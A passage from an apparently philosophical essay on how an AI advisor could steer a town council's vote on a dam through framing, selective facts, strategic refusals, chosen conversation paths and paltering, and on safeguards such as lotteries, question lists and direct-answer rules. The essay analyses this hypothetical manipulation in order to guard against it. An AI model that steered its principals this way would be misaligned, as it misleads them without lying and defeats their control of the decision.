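A fair lottery makes the wording independent of the advisor's aims. If the predicted votes had been reversed, the draw would still have given the council the same wording. This also partly answers the objection about alien control that Schmidt sets out, since a lottery has no will to impose.

But the wording has the same effect on the people who hear it. Choosing it by lottery is like replacing the opponent's parked car in the earlier example with a snowdrift, because the voter misses the vote either way.

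Suppose that 60 percent of people accept a proposal under one wording and 40 percent accept it under another. Out of 1,000 askers, at least 200 would then accept it only under the first wording, because otherwise the two totals couldn't differ by 200. The random choice of wording determines what these people decide. It could determine what all 1,000 decide, since the percentages would be the same if 600 people accepted only under the first wording and the other 400 only under the second.

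If each of the 1,000 people gets a separate, randomly chosen wording, the effects largely cancel out and about 500 accept. With 200 people whose choice depends on the wording, the total will seldom differ from 500 by more than 15.

However, 50 percent is only the midpoint between these two wordings, and there is no particular reason to consider it neutral. The average depends on which wordings the person drawing up the list includes. Adding a third wording that 70 percent accept would raise it to 57 percent. Replacing the original pair with three slight variations on the more popular wording and one copy of the other would make it 55 percent.

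Averages also don't help anyone who gets only one draw. In *The Cafeteria*, an excerpt from *Nudge* published by Thrive Global, Thaler and Sunstein grant that a random food order is "in one sense neutral", but add that if a school system draws a separate order for each school, the children at some schools will eat less healthily than those at others.

The council is in the same position, because it votes on its dam once. Suppose one draw sets the wording for all nine councillors, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of voting for removal under one wording and 40 percent under the other. The chance of a majority for removal is then 73 percent under the first wording and 27 percent under the second. In at least 46 of every 100 such towns, whether the dam is removed depends on the draw.

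Drawing the wording separately for each councillor, much as rotation gives different voters different ballots, helps in some cases. Suppose four councillors are set on removal, two are set on repair, and three will go with whatever wording they hear. With a single draw for everyone, repair wins half the time. With separate draws, repair wins only if all three get the wording that favors it, which happens one time in eight, so removal, which most of the decided councillors favor, usually wins. But if four votes are fixed on each side, the ninth councillor's draw decides the outcome under both methods.

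If the council's decision on the dam depends on which true wording it hears, choosing the wording at random amounts to deciding by coin toss. The council could toss a coin openly after a deadlocked debate, and everyone would know how it had reached its decision. When the wording is random instead, the councillors may believe that they were persuaded.

Choosing the framing by lottery works better over a long series of questions, because random choices don't consistently push people toward one goal, as an advisor's aims would. But a lucky draw on the school question doesn't undo the harm to farmers who lost their water after an unlucky one.

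### Should anyone have a veto?

Ivanković and Moles argue that lotteries face a dilemma. If the draw is final, it may produce a predictably harmful arrangement, such as the display of iron-supplemented food. If the manager may reject harmful arrangements, she is shaping people's choices again, and they ask why she shouldn't then also reject arrangements that do no good. At that point, it is doubtful whether the lottery has eliminated the choice architect.

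The same problem arises for the dam. A true answer might mention the fault on the last page, after a history of the valley, or describe it in terms only an engineer could follow. If the draw is final, the council will sometimes get such an answer. But anyone who can strike out answers can also steer the council. Suppose the lottery contains twenty wordings, ten that each give removal a 60 percent chance and ten that each give it a 40 percent chance. Each veto of a 40 percent wording as unclear might look reasonable by itself, but striking out five raises the average chance of removal from 50 to 53 percent, and striking out nine raises it to 58.

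A veto after the draw is worse, because whoever holds it can consider a particular result and decide whether to keep it. James was in that position with his inherited layout.

Still, a manager who strikes out harmful arrangements doesn't have to strike out useless ones too. The town could allow a veto on a single narrow ground, such as that test readers couldn't say afterwards how likely the fault was. Someone other than the advisor could apply this test before the draw, without predicting the vote. This would bring back a designer, as Ivanković and Moles say, but that designer would have much less room to steer.

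### Can one randomize a diagnosis?

Some presentations seem impossible to randomize. Ivanković and Moles take an example from Shlomo Cohen's *Nudging and Informed Consent* (2013), about a doctor who knows how framing affects patients. They find it hard to imagine him randomizing how he presents the diagnosis or the treatments to a patient who has asked for his help. They find a randomized park or cafeteria almost as hard to imagine.

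Written information can practically be framed at random. *Effects of Patient Portal Message Framing on Treatment Preferences and Expectations* reports an experiment in which American adults read one of three randomly assigned messages about the same scan of a torn knee cartilage. Those whose message described the tear as damage were more likely to prefer invasive treatment. A hospital could easily do the same with real patients, but some of them would then have knee surgery because of the message they were randomly assigned. That seems a better objection than impracticality. An online version of a cafeteria that arranges its food at random is also possible. Britain's Food Standards Agency used a random order of products in a simulated supermarket as the baseline for testing other orders.

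A conversation is harder to randomize. *How Do Physicians Frame Medical Information in Talks With Their Patients* compared what physicians said with the bare content of each statement and never found an exact match. Even in "Then you can continue with it", the word "then" presents the advice as following from what the patient has just said. A doctor makes many such choices in response to the patient and has no list of options to pick from at random. Things other than words may also influence the patient. In *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge* (2022), Gelfand imagines a physician who wears surgical scrubs instead of a white coat because she believes this will make her patient more likely to agree to surgery.

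An advisor's first written answer is more like the message about the scan. But once the councillors start asking follow-up questions, the advisor is in the doctor's position, and its replies could undo any effect of the draw.

Grill objects that randomizing is usually unnecessary. He accepts that it avoids intended nudging, "though this seems silly". In his view, an artificial setting isn't morally neutral just because nobody intended its effects, and if changing it would take no effort, leaving it alone needs as much justification as changing it. A wording therefore deserves no special credit for being chosen at random.

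A lottery can produce silly answers. If three sentences about the concrete build on one another, a random order will keep them in sequence only one time in six. The town could shuffle whole topics instead, but someone would have to decide where each topic begins and ends.

Grill's objection is weaker when two wordings are equally clear. Randomizing looks silly in a cafeteria because the director has a legitimate aim, such as her customers' health, and randomizing would sacrifice it. The advisor has no such aim for the dam, so it gives up nothing by choosing at random between "4 percent faulty" and "96 percent sound".

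### Who writes the tickets?

A lottery is only as fair as the set of answers in it, and the advisor is the obvious one to write them. Suppose it wants the dam removed. It could write ten answers that differ in tone, order and length but would all lead the council to vote for removal. A fair draw among them would not change the result, and the councillors might well trust the advisor more after seeing ten different answers and a public drawing.

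The town could require tickets to come in pairs that state the same fact in opposite ways, such as "4 percent faulty" and "96 percent sound". The advisor would then find it hard to slant the wording of the fault, but it would still choose which other facts to include.

If the advisor can foresee the draw, it can also choose those facts to suit the wording. For example, if it wants the dam repaired and knows that the more alarming description of the fault will come up, it can add a paragraph about the forty farms that it would otherwise have left out. The advisor will then have determined the council's vote, even though the description was picked by lottery.

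To prevent this, the advisor has to finish every version of the answer before the draw, and it must be unable to predict the result. An ordinary computer program generates its numbers from a starting value, which a superior advisor might find out or infer. A physical drawing in front of witnesses, like California's, is safer. But the advisor still knows the odds, so it can choose facts that will lead to repair under either wording over facts that will do so only under the reassuring one. Randomizing the wording therefore gives little protection against an advisor that is free to select the facts.

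### Showing every wording

The council could instead hear all the wordings at once. According to Chwang's *Consent's Been Framed* (2015), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp favor this approach in medicine, where a doctor would tell patients both how many people survive an operation and how many die. Chwang objects that the order of the figures can then influence the decision, as the choice of wording did before. A patient who focuses on whatever comes first might agree to an operation with "90% survival, 10% mortality" and refuse one with "10% mortality, 90% survival". A pie chart would avoid both words, but a patient whose eye goes to red might decide differently if the colors for survival and death were swapped.

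The evidence also suggests that the choices of people who see both wordings don't fall halfway between the choices of people who see only one. Peng, He and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, analyzed the choices of 404 first-year medical students in China. In their scenario, half of surgery patients die during treatment, but 40 percent are alive after five years. Nobody dies during radiation therapy, but only 20 percent are alive after five years.

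Some of the students were advising a patient and answered on a scale from 1 (certainly radiation) to 6 (certainly surgery). They averaged 3.41 after reading only about survivors, 2.16 after reading only about deaths, and 3.03 after reading about both. The average for both was closer to the survivors-only average, since the midpoint between the single wordings is 2.79, and it didn't differ significantly from the survivors-only average. Peng and colleagues also describe an experiment by Armstrong and others that used graphs. People who saw only mortality curves were less likely to prefer preventive surgery than people who saw survival curves, either alone or with mortality curves.

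In Gaines's survey, by contrast, showing people both wordings produced a result outside the range produced by either wording alone. It would therefore be a mistake to treat what people choose after seeing both as their true preference. The wording made no significant difference among the students who were choosing for themselves, which is mildly worrying for a council because its members mostly decide for other people.

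Chwang gives up on finding a privileged wording and argues that what matters is whether a person who agrees under one wording would still have agreed under any other. This is different from asking what she would choose if she were immune to framing, which is hard to find out and would replace her actual consent with a hypothetical one. Showing her every wording is useful only if it makes her decision stable in this sense, and it might have to be combined with other methods. Chwang cites a study in which framing effects on medical decisions disappeared when people filled in a questionnaire listing the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment and the information that mattered most to them.

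Chwang also considers the objection that different methods could produce different stable decisions. A patient might accept an operation under every wording when told to think like a scientist, but refuse it under every wording when told to think like an insurance agent. Chwang doubts that this happens in practice. If it does, the town shouldn't leave the choice of method to the advisor either.

The town could use randomization to test for stability by showing one wording to 500 randomly chosen residents and another to a different 500, then asking each group how it would vote. A gap of 20 points would be hard to miss in groups of that size, and no actual decision would depend on which wording someone was shown. A small gap wouldn't prove that the wording had no sway over the councillors, since opposite shifts can cancel out and councillors may react differently from residents. But a large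 gap would give the council reason to keep deliberating or to admit that it has no settled view. Showing every wording can therefore work for a few important figures if the council has time to reconsider them and knows what it will do if its vote changes.

### Choosing the wording in advance

The council could also choose how the advisor presents information. Reijula and Hertwig propose a similar approach for individuals, called self-nudging. People learn how their surroundings affect their choices and then arrange those surroundings themselves, which they say sidesteps concerns about paternalism and manipulation. The council might give the advisor a standing order to report every risk as a chance of failure, list options alphabetically and put costs last.

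This differs from a lottery because the council itself intends the effect. Wilkinson allows that manipulation may not be wrong when its target agrees to it. He would have welcomed automatic enrollment in a pension, since it took him eight years to join one. A council's agreement is more complicated than one person's, because a majority can adopt a standing order over the objections of the other members.

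A standing order also influences decisions in the same direction every time. If the council always hears about chances of failure, it may remove more dams and bridges over the years than if it had heard about chances of safety. A lottery wouldn't consistently favor one outcome. The council should therefore adopt its rule before anyone can tell which side it will help in a particular dispute, and review it from time to time. It also needs to know how different wordings tend to affect decisions. If it asks the advisor, the advisor can steer it by influencing which rule it chooses, but experiments on residents could provide some of that knowledge independently.

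### Giving the draw to someone else

A lottery would be more trustworthy if the advisor neither wrote the answers nor ran the draw. The advisor could supply the facts, the farmers could write one version of the answer and the householders another, and the clerk could draw between them in public. Both versions would have to be final before the draw, and nobody could veto the result. The advisor might still check each version for false statements, but it would have to name the error and let the people who wrote that version correct it. Otherwise, the advisor could reshape both versions to suit itself.

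This arrangement needs groups with opposing interests and enough skill to write well. It leaves out anyone who belongs to neither group, such as a resident who wants to lower the water level and keep the dam. And if the council reads only the version drawn, it will miss the other party's case.

The council would do better to read both versions and use the lottery only to decide which comes first, since there is no better reason for one order than the other. The clerk could draw lots so that five councillors start with one version and four with the other. California does something similar with its ballots. But the farmers and the householders can write only about what they know. If the advisor hasn't told either group about the chemical reaction in the concrete, both versions will omit it.

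## Answering only when asked

The town could also allow the advisor to speak only when answering the council's questions. Under this rule, the advisor never raises a subject or comments on a plan that nobody has asked about, or adds a warning unless the question calls for one.

The best defense of the rule is that the asker sets the agenda and invites the influence. An advisor that could speak at any time might bring up the dam a week before an election, or keep the council so busy with a leaking library roof that it never discussed the dam. Under the rule, the council decides what to discuss and when to stop. If the answer to its question changes its mind, the council may dislike that answer but can't call it an intrusion.

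Lobbyists and newspapers influence councils largely by choosing which subjects to raise and when, and an advisor that answers only when asked can do neither. But the rule doesn't make the advisor's answers less influential, and it may make them more so. In the user studies by Giacchetta and colleagues, people seemed to follow information more when they had asked for it.

### Is asking a form of consent?

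In this defense, a question counts as consent to any true answer. A council that asks about the dam does agree to hear about it and accepts that its views may change. It is much less clear that the council agrees to hear about the fault before the farms. To agree to that order, it would have to know that the advisor could have put the farms first and that doing so would have led to a different vote.

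By asking a question, the council doesn't automatically consent to the advisor picking whichever true answer it thinks best. People do often consent to selections they can't see. A diner who asks the chef to choose her dinner doesn't know what else was in the kitchen, but she has explicitly let the chef choose, she knows the chef wants her to enjoy the meal, and she will find out within the hour whether she does. The council may also explicitly let the advisor choose, but the advisor would then decide any vote that depends on the answer.

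Nor does a majority's question show that the other councillors consented, let alone the farmers and householders.

### Who benefits from setting the agenda

Control of the agenda is most useful to people who know what to ask. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had a representative sample of adults write prompts asking a chatbot how to spend and invest. They then simulated the lives of people who followed the advice of GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. The advice would have moved most people closer to the best choices under the standard economic theory of lifetime saving.

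But the models recommended different amounts of stock to men and women. Choukhmane and colleagues attribute two-thirds of that difference to men and women asking different questions. The remaining third appeared when the researchers added gender labels to otherwise identical prompts, so people didn't fully control the advice they got, even when they asked the same thing. According to MIT Sloan (2026), prompts from people who knew more about finance, or had used AI before, led to higher simulated wealth.

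A field experiment on real decisions had a similar result. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) gave households access to a chatbot that could help them appeal their property tax. The share who appealed without a human agent rose from 41.4 to 50.5 percent. The increase was smaller among less advantaged households, although Holz and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

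In the town, farmers who have depended on the dam for decades will probably ask about silt, spillways and water rights, while a householder may ask only whether she is safe. An advisor that answers exactly what each person asks will help the farmers more, even though it favors no one.

### A conversation in three questions

The rule assumes that the council's questions are its own, but every question after the first depends partly on the earlier answers.

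Suppose the council begins by asking why it has to decide about the dam this year. The advisor could truthfully reply that there is a 4 percent chance the dam has a hidden fault, or that the dam needs 12 million in repairs to keep supplying forty farms.

If the council hears about the fault, it will naturally ask what would happen if the dam failed, and learn that the water would flood 150 houses. Its third question will be how much it would cost to remove the dam. The answer is 9 million, less than the cost of repair, and the council will vote for removal.

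If the council hears about the farms instead, it will ask whether they could get water elsewhere, and learn that they couldn't. Its third question is how soon the repairs could start. The answer is next spring, and the council votes for repair, although nobody has mentioned a fault or a flood.

A suspicious councillor reading the transcript would find little to object to in the second and third answers, because each of those questions had only one sensible answer. All the steering happened in the first answer, which led the council away from one line of questions and toward another that the councillors will remember as their own idea.

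An advisor that can predict votes can presumably predict questions too. If it has ten admissible answers at each of three turns, it chooses among 1,000 possible conversations. It can look for one that ends in removal if it prefers that outcome, and even without a preference it can predict how each one will end.

The council can protect itself to some extent by writing down its questions before it hears any answers. If "What could go wrong?" is on the list, the fault should come up whatever the advisor says first. Follow-up questions are often the most useful, and the council would learn much less without them, so it could ask them after going through the written list. Even then, a council that has consulted the advisor for years will have learned partly from it which questions are worth writing down.

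### Refusing to answer

The rule doesn't require the advisor to answer every question, but the council will draw conclusions from a refusal. Declining might therefore sway the vote too, even when it looks safer than any answer.

Suppose 1,000 towns ask whether their dam has a hidden fault, and 40 of the dams do. The advisor declines to answer those 40 towns because it doesn't want to cause alarm. For unrelated reasons, it also declines to answer 96 of the 960 towns whose dams are sound. A council that hears "I cannot say" should then put the chance of a fault at 40 in 136, or 29 percent, up from 4 percent before it asked.

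The council learns nothing about the dam from a refusal only if the advisor would have refused just as often whatever the truth was. Navies that neither confirm nor deny that a ship carries nuclear weapons have to give the same answer about ships that carry none. The council could similarly rule out questions on whole subjects in advance, such as its members' private lives, but it can hardly rule out questions about its own dam.

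An advisor that wanted to avoid steering might refuse to answer whenever its admissible answers would lead to different votes. This would leave the council without help on close decisions, where it needs help most. It also wouldn't stop the steering, because the advisor can predict how the council will vote after a refusal. For example, if the councillors lean toward repairing the dam when they have no advice, refusing to answer leads them to repair it.

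Silence about things nobody asked about is different because the rule requires it, so the council can't learn anything from it. Grossman's apple seller gives himself away by keeping quiet, since he was free to speak. But people may still read something into the advisor's silence. A council that has consulted the advisor every week for ten years could easily assume it would have heard by now if anything were wrong with the dam.

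### The warning nobody asked for

The advisor can foresee which questions the council will never ask. If no councillor has heard of the chemical reaction that swells old concrete, and no likely answer will bring it up, the advisor knows the council will vote without considering it. Under a strict rule, the advisor isn't steering the council, because the rule leaves it no choice. Whoever adopted the rule is responsible, and they will have a hard time defending it to the people in the 150 houses.

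The UK Supreme Court considered a similar silence in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (Kerr and Reed, 2015). Nadine Montgomery, a diabetic woman just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic women tend to have large babies, and they have a 9 to 10 percent risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the mother's pelvis. Montgomery's obstetrician, Dina McLellan, never mentioned this risk. During the birth the baby's shoulders got stuck, he was short of oxygen for 12 minutes, and he was born with cerebral palsy. He would have been unharmed if delivered by caesarean section.

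McLellan explained that the risk of a grave injury to the baby was very small. She also believed that if she mentioned shoulder dystocia, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she thought was not in the mothers' interest. She was deliberately steering the mothers for what she saw as their own good, and she did it only by staying silent.

McLellan also said that Montgomery had not asked her "specifically about exact risks", and that she would have told Montgomery if she had asked. But Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The Scottish courts decided that this only expressed concern, and that a doctor has to explain the risks when a patient asks about them specifically.

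They relied on a 1985 case in which Lord Diplock argued for telling only those who ask. He thought that a patient who wants to know about the risks can ask, and the doctor will then tell him. Unrequested warnings, in his view, can only put people off a treatment that the doctor believes they need.

Kerr and Reed found this rule "profoundly unsatisfactory". People can't ask about a danger they don't know exists, so the rule denies information to those who need it most. It also forces courts to draw very fine distinctions between asking a question and voicing a worry. And most patients feel too intimidated, at least to some degree, to question a doctor freely. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risk in a recommended treatment, and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably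 consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

These objections apply at least as strongly to the council. Montgomery had a degree in molecular biology, had worked for a pharmaceutical company, and had a mother and a sister who were doctors, but she didn't ask the question that would have got her an answer. The gap in knowledge about dams between the council and the advisor will be far wider than the gap in knowledge about childbirth between Montgomery and McLellan.

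McLellan did not mention the risk because she predicted that her patient would choose a caesarean if told about it. The court treated that prediction as evidence that she should have mentioned it, since it showed that the risk mattered to the decision. An advisor that can predict votes would be very good at applying this test. It would have a reason to mention the swelling concrete if doing so would change a vote.

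But that works less well for a council than for a patient. Montgomery was deciding about her own delivery, and her doctor could have gone through all the main risks with her. Disclosing every fact that might change any of nine votes would again leave the council with 40,000 pages and the question of who summarizes them. The court said in its judgment that bombarding people with technical information doesn't fulfill the duty.

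The judgment allows a doctor to withhold a risk if disclosing it would seriously damage the patient's health, but not merely to stop her from making a choice the doctor considers wrong. In a separate opinion, Lady Hale thought that McLellan's reasons did not look purely medical. They seemed to express a view that natural birth was morally preferable, which was a question for the mother to decide. An advisor that kept quiet about the fault because it valued farming would be open to the same criticism.

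### Letting some warnings through

Unrequested advice can help people. *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025), by the British behavioral research company BIT, reports an online experiment with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. Some could click for an AI's advice, while others saw it without asking. In a scenario about choosing a meeting room, showing people the advice significantly reduced the sunk cost bias, the tendency to stick with something because one has already paid for it. A council that has spent millions on its dam might benefit from similar advice, but it is unlikely to ask for help with a bias it hasn't noticed.

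The simplest way to allow such help is a standing request. The council could ask the advisor once to tell it about anything important, and every later warning would then technically be an answer. But this would restore most of the influence that the rule removed, because the advisor knows thousands of important things and could again choose which to raise and when. A narrower request would be safer, such as one limited to dangers to life within the town. The council could also say what it doesn't want to hear, much as a patient may tell her doctor she would rather not discuss the risks.

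A threshold leaves the advisor less to decide, because the council would set in advance how likely and how serious a danger has to be before the advisor must speak. Britain's General Medical Council tells doctors to mention any risk of a serious outcome, even a very small one, and less serious complications if they are frequent.

Kerr and Reed warn that a percentage alone cannot show how important a risk is, because that also depends on the person's situation and the alternatives. In an Australian case they discuss, a patient who was already blind in one eye faced an operation that could blind the other. A fixed threshold would not have accounted for the existing blindness, which made the risk so serious.

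Thresholds are also easy to get around, even for someone who means well. McLellan would have offered Montgomery a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms. She estimated 3.9, but for a birth five days earlier than she had planned. She also ignored the scan's 10 percent margin of error, since allowing for it would have meant operating on virtually all diabetic mothers. The baby weighed 4.25 kilograms. An advisor could similarly split the dam's 4 percent chance of a fault into two faults of 2 percent each, so that neither reached a threshold of 3 percent. The council therefore has to specify how to measure a danger as well as how large it must be.

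A list of questions that other people have asked would more directly help those who don't know what to ask. MIT Sloan suggests that people may need guidance on asking better financial questions, and a town with an old dam may need similar guidance. If the council could see what 500 other towns had asked about their dams, it would very likely find a question about the concrete. The council would still do the asking, so it would keep control of the agenda.

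The list won't help with a danger nobody has thought of yet. If the other towns all consulted the same advisor, its answers will have shaped their later questions, so the list may also be less independent than it looks. Questions from engineers' inspection manuals or inquiries into past dam failures would be safer.

The council would probably do best to combine a list with a threshold. If the dam is going to fail tonight, there is no time to work through a list, and hardly anybody would mind the interruption. If only grave and urgent dangers met the threshold, the advisor would have few chances to steer. The list could cover everything else, including the swelling concrete if it is a problem for the next decade rather than this week.

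### What genetic counselors tried

For decades, the genetic counseling profession held a related rule, that counselors should be non-directive. Counselors advise people about inherited conditions, often when someone is deciding whether to take a test or continue a pregnancy. *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name* reports how Polish clinical geneticists defined the term. Of the 31 who offered a definition, 21 mentioned giving the patient full and true information, 21 having no impact on her decision, and 17 enabling her to decide independently. Some also mentioned withholding their own opinions.

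A non-directive counselor volunteers the risks and recommends nothing, which is nearly the reverse of what McLellan did when she recommended a vaginal delivery without volunteering the main risk. People who see such a counselor therefore don't have to ask for a warning to get one. But it is hard to give people full information without influencing them.

Counselors have found the rule difficult to follow. In 1997, Michie and colleagues counted advice and evaluative remarks in real consultations and found both. An evaluative remark, such as calling a result "good news", can steer a patient without recommending anything.

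*Professionals' views on providing personalized recurrence risks for de novo mutations* summarizes several doubts about whether anyone can be fully non-directive. The counselor and the client don't meet as equals, and framing can steer people unintentionally. Midwives and obstetricians have also reported being directive at times, partly because patients asked them for more direction.

Genetic counseling trainees in China faced the same conflict in role-play, according to *Applying and assessing the PEERS model on genetic counseling training in China*. They thought guidance was crucial when they played patients but were reluctant to give it when they played professionals. Some said they were openly directive in real clinics because families of disabled children get too little support from the state. A counselor could have told families about that lack of support without telling them what to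 do about it.

Despite these difficulties, the field hasn't gone back to telling patients what to do. In interviews for *Non-directivity as a guiding category in human genetic counselling*, many German geneticists remembered the turn to non-directive counseling from about 1990 as strengthening patients' autonomy. The later debate is more about where the rule should apply. *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* finds that non-directiveness still has a place in decisions about reproduction and prenatal testing, and in predictive testing for conditions that doctors can't yet do anything about. These decisions depend on personal values, so a professional's recommendation is generally out of place.

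The same work warns against a version of the rule in which the counselor gives a lot of information and then becomes passive. Patients may feel that the counselor is indifferent or has abandoned them. An advisor that answered exactly what the council asked and then fell silent could leave nine worried people feeling much the same. It could still help them think without recommending a vote, for instance by explaining what a 4 percent chance means.

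The geneticists' distinction is also useful for the town. Whether a farm matters more than a house depends on the council's values, so the advisor should not recommend an answer. But the council would lose little by asking which grade of concrete to buy, because the council's values don't affect which one will last longest under water.

### From information to advice

Chatbots readily move from informing people to advising them. In a 2026 trial by Gorodnichenko and Heil, an AI assistant turned talk about inflation into advice to cut spending, which changed people's plans. Someone who asks about inflation has agreed to hear about it, but not necessarily to be told how to run their household.

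Cutting back was also only one of several reasonable responses. In the textbook view, people who expect prices to rise should buy sooner. *What households think monetary policy does* (2026) finds that households tend to spend less instead, most plausibly because they want a buffer against higher living costs. Either response could be sensible, depending on a family's savings and how secure its income is. An assistant that recommends spending less has therefore made a choice for the household, even if many households would have made the same one.

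The obvious remedy is to forbid advice. FCA's *Money talks* (2025) describes a chatbot pilot by Britain's financial regulator. One of the prompts told the model not to give financial advice, to keep its information accurate, relevant and simple, and to define each financial term and give an example.

A model that answers only when asked would not tell someone who asks about inflation to cut their spending, but it still has to pick an example. If it describes a weekly grocery bill that keeps rising, the person may decide to economize, and if it describes a sofa that will cost more next year, they may decide to buy one now.

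## Literal and very short answers

If a question has exactly one true answer and the advisor may say nothing else, the advisor can't steer by choosing its answer, however well it predicts the vote. The council could therefore ask only such questions and insist on literal answers. If the council asks whether removing the dam would be cheaper than repairing it, the advisor may know that a truthful "yes" will win votes for removal, but it has no other true answer to give.

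### Questions with one true answer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* quotes Belnap and Steel, who define a direct answer as one that "completely, but just completely, answers the question". A direct answer needn't be true. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" has two direct answers, and exactly one is true if the meeting took place.

Groenendijk and Stokhof extended this idea to questions that call for a list. On their account, "Who is coming for dinner?" has a single complete true answer, such as "Paul and Nina, and nobody else". Suppose the dam has three gates and the council asks which of them leak. There are eight possible complete answers, from none to all three, and exactly one is true. The advisor has to name the leaking gates in some order, but the council can tell it to go from left to right.

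The account works less well for conditional questions, such as "If Ann is coming, will Bill come?" Suppose both are coming. The complete answer might be that both are coming, or only that Bill will come if Ann does, and nothing outside the theory seems to settle which. Councils often ask conditional questions. If this one asks whether a repaired dam would last fifty years, an advisor that foresees a vote for removal could reply that the town won't repair it. That may be true, but it leaves the council's question unanswered.

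With other questions, people don't want a complete list. *Questions and Relevance* (Van Rooy, 2004) gives the examples "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" and "Who has got a light?", where one place or one person is enough. If the council asks how it could pay for the repairs, "by raising the property tax" and "with a thirty-year loan" may each be a true and sufficient answer. An advisor that knows two councillors hate the property tax could decide the vote by choosing which answer to give. The council could instead ask for every way to pay, but a list of ways to raise 12 million has no obvious end.

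### Where the choice comes back

Vague words leave the advisor a choice of answers even to a yes-or-no question such as "Is the dam safe?" The council can fix this by asking whether the chance of failure in the next ten years is below 1 percent, but then it has to pick the figure itself. If it asks the advisor to suggest a sensible one, the advisor again has a choice.

Some questions are grammatically ambiguous. "Is the fault in the foundation or the spillway?" can be a request to say which one, or a yes-or-no question to which "yes" is a complete answer.

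A question that presupposes something false may also have no true direct answer. "When did an inspector last pass the dam?" presupposes that an inspector once passed it. If none ever has, the advisor can only stay silent or correct the question. Correcting it is plainly better, but most theorists don't count a correction as a direct answer, so the town would have to make an exception to its rule. The advisor could then choose between corrections. If nobody has ever inspected the dam, "No inspector has ever passed it" and "No inspector has ever seen it" are both true, but the first suggests that the dam failed its inspections.

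Questions about causes leave an advisor much more choice of answer. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that a why-question is not definite until it is clear what the fact is being contrasted with. Asking why birds fly south for the winter when mammals don't is different from asking why birds fly south rather than north. If the council asks why its dam is at risk, the answer may be poor concrete if the contrast is with a sound dam elsewhere, or years of skipped maintenance if the contrast is with the same dam when it was new. The first answer places the blame on builders who died long ago, and the second places it on people who may be in the room. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen's theory lets almost anything count as an answer to almost any why-question. Whether or not that objection is fair to the theory, a clever advisor could use why-questions in much this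 way.

Specifying the contrast helps, but a single event can still have several causes. A match lights because someone strikes it and because the air contains oxygen. An advisor allowed to name only one cause has to choose which one to give.

The question "What is the best thing to do about the dam?" has exactly one true answer only if there is a fact about how much a farm matters compared with a house. If there is no such fact, any answer is only a recommendation.

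A true answer can be more or less detailed. Van Rooy's example is the question "Where do you live?" Someone who wants to post a letter needs the full address, but someone wondering whether the city is worth a visit needs only its name. On van Rooy's theory, the right answer is the most relevant one that takes the least effort, and one measure of relevance is how far an answer goes toward settling the asker's decision. The theory describes helpful people well, but an advisor that followed it would have to start from the council's decision. The shortest answer that settles that decision is "Remove it" or "Repair it".

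The philosopher David Braun holds that any information about a person answers the question of who they are, even the fact that they are over three inches tall. An advisor held only to that standard could tell the council almost anything and still count as having answered. The town therefore has to specify the level of detail it wants, for instance by asking for costs to the nearest million. Careful wording can close many of the other gaps too, but the question of what is best will not become a purely factual question about dams, however the town words it.

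### Saying and implying

Even an answer that leaves the advisor no choice can mislead the council, because people infer more from an answer than its literal meaning. The philosopher H. P. Grice called this extra content implicature. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she says she has to work. Alan will infer that she isn't going, because he assumes she is responding to his question. If she does have to work but plans to go to the party afterwards, she has misled him without lying.

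Suppose the council asks whether its dam is sound, and the advisor replies, "No inspection has found a fault." The reply is true, but only because nobody has ever inspected the dam. The councillors will assume that somebody has, since there would otherwise be little point in mentioning inspections. They now believe in evidence that doesn't exist, although the advisor has said nothing false.

A rule that allows only direct answers would rule out this reply, because it doesn't say whether the dam is sound. But suppose the council asks, "Has any inspection found a fault?" The only true direct answer is "no", and the councillors will draw the same false conclusion from it, even though the advisor had no choice of answer and so didn't steer them. They would have done better to ask whether the last inspection found a fault. That question presupposes an inspection, so an advisor allowed to correct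 false presuppositions would have told them there had never been one.

### Misleading people with true statements

Using true statements to create a false impression is called paltering. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) tested how well it works. In one experiment, 80 students each played a landowner negotiating face to face with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The students knew that the land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing, and that the buyer's company built housing, but the buyer planned a commercial development. The researchers prompted each student to ask about the buyer's plans, and trained the buyers to answer in one of three ways.

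| The buyer's answer | Sellers who then believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 92 percent | $53.6 million |
| A palter, such as "We have only ever developed residential property before" | 8 percent | $46.5 million |
| A lie, that the land was for housing | 3 percent | $45.2 million |

The palter and the lie did not differ significantly in their effect on beliefs or prices. Until the sellers learned the truth, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally, so they did not suspect anything.

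In a second experiment, 98 pairs negotiated by online chat, and this time participants played the buyers too. When the researchers told buyers to palter, 83 percent of sellers wrongly expected housing, compared with 38 percent when they told buyers to answer accurately. The second figure is high partly because only about half of the buyers told to answer accurately did so. A fifth of that group paltered instead, perhaps because it didn't feel like lying. The buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7 on average, while their sellers rated it at 2.8 after learning the facts.

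Journals have retracted other papers by one of the five researchers, Francesca Gino, because of concerns about the data, so it matters who collected the data here. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of the other four researchers say that Gino was not involved in collecting the data for these experiments, and the fourth doesn't know.

The results suggest that requiring an advisor only to tell the truth does very little, but they are fairly encouraging about requiring direct answers. The sellers asked whether the buyer would use the land for commercial development, and the only true answer was "yes." The buyers could mislead the sellers with true statements because nothing forced them to answer the question. If the sellers had insisted on a yes or a no, the buyers would have had to tell the truth or lie outright.

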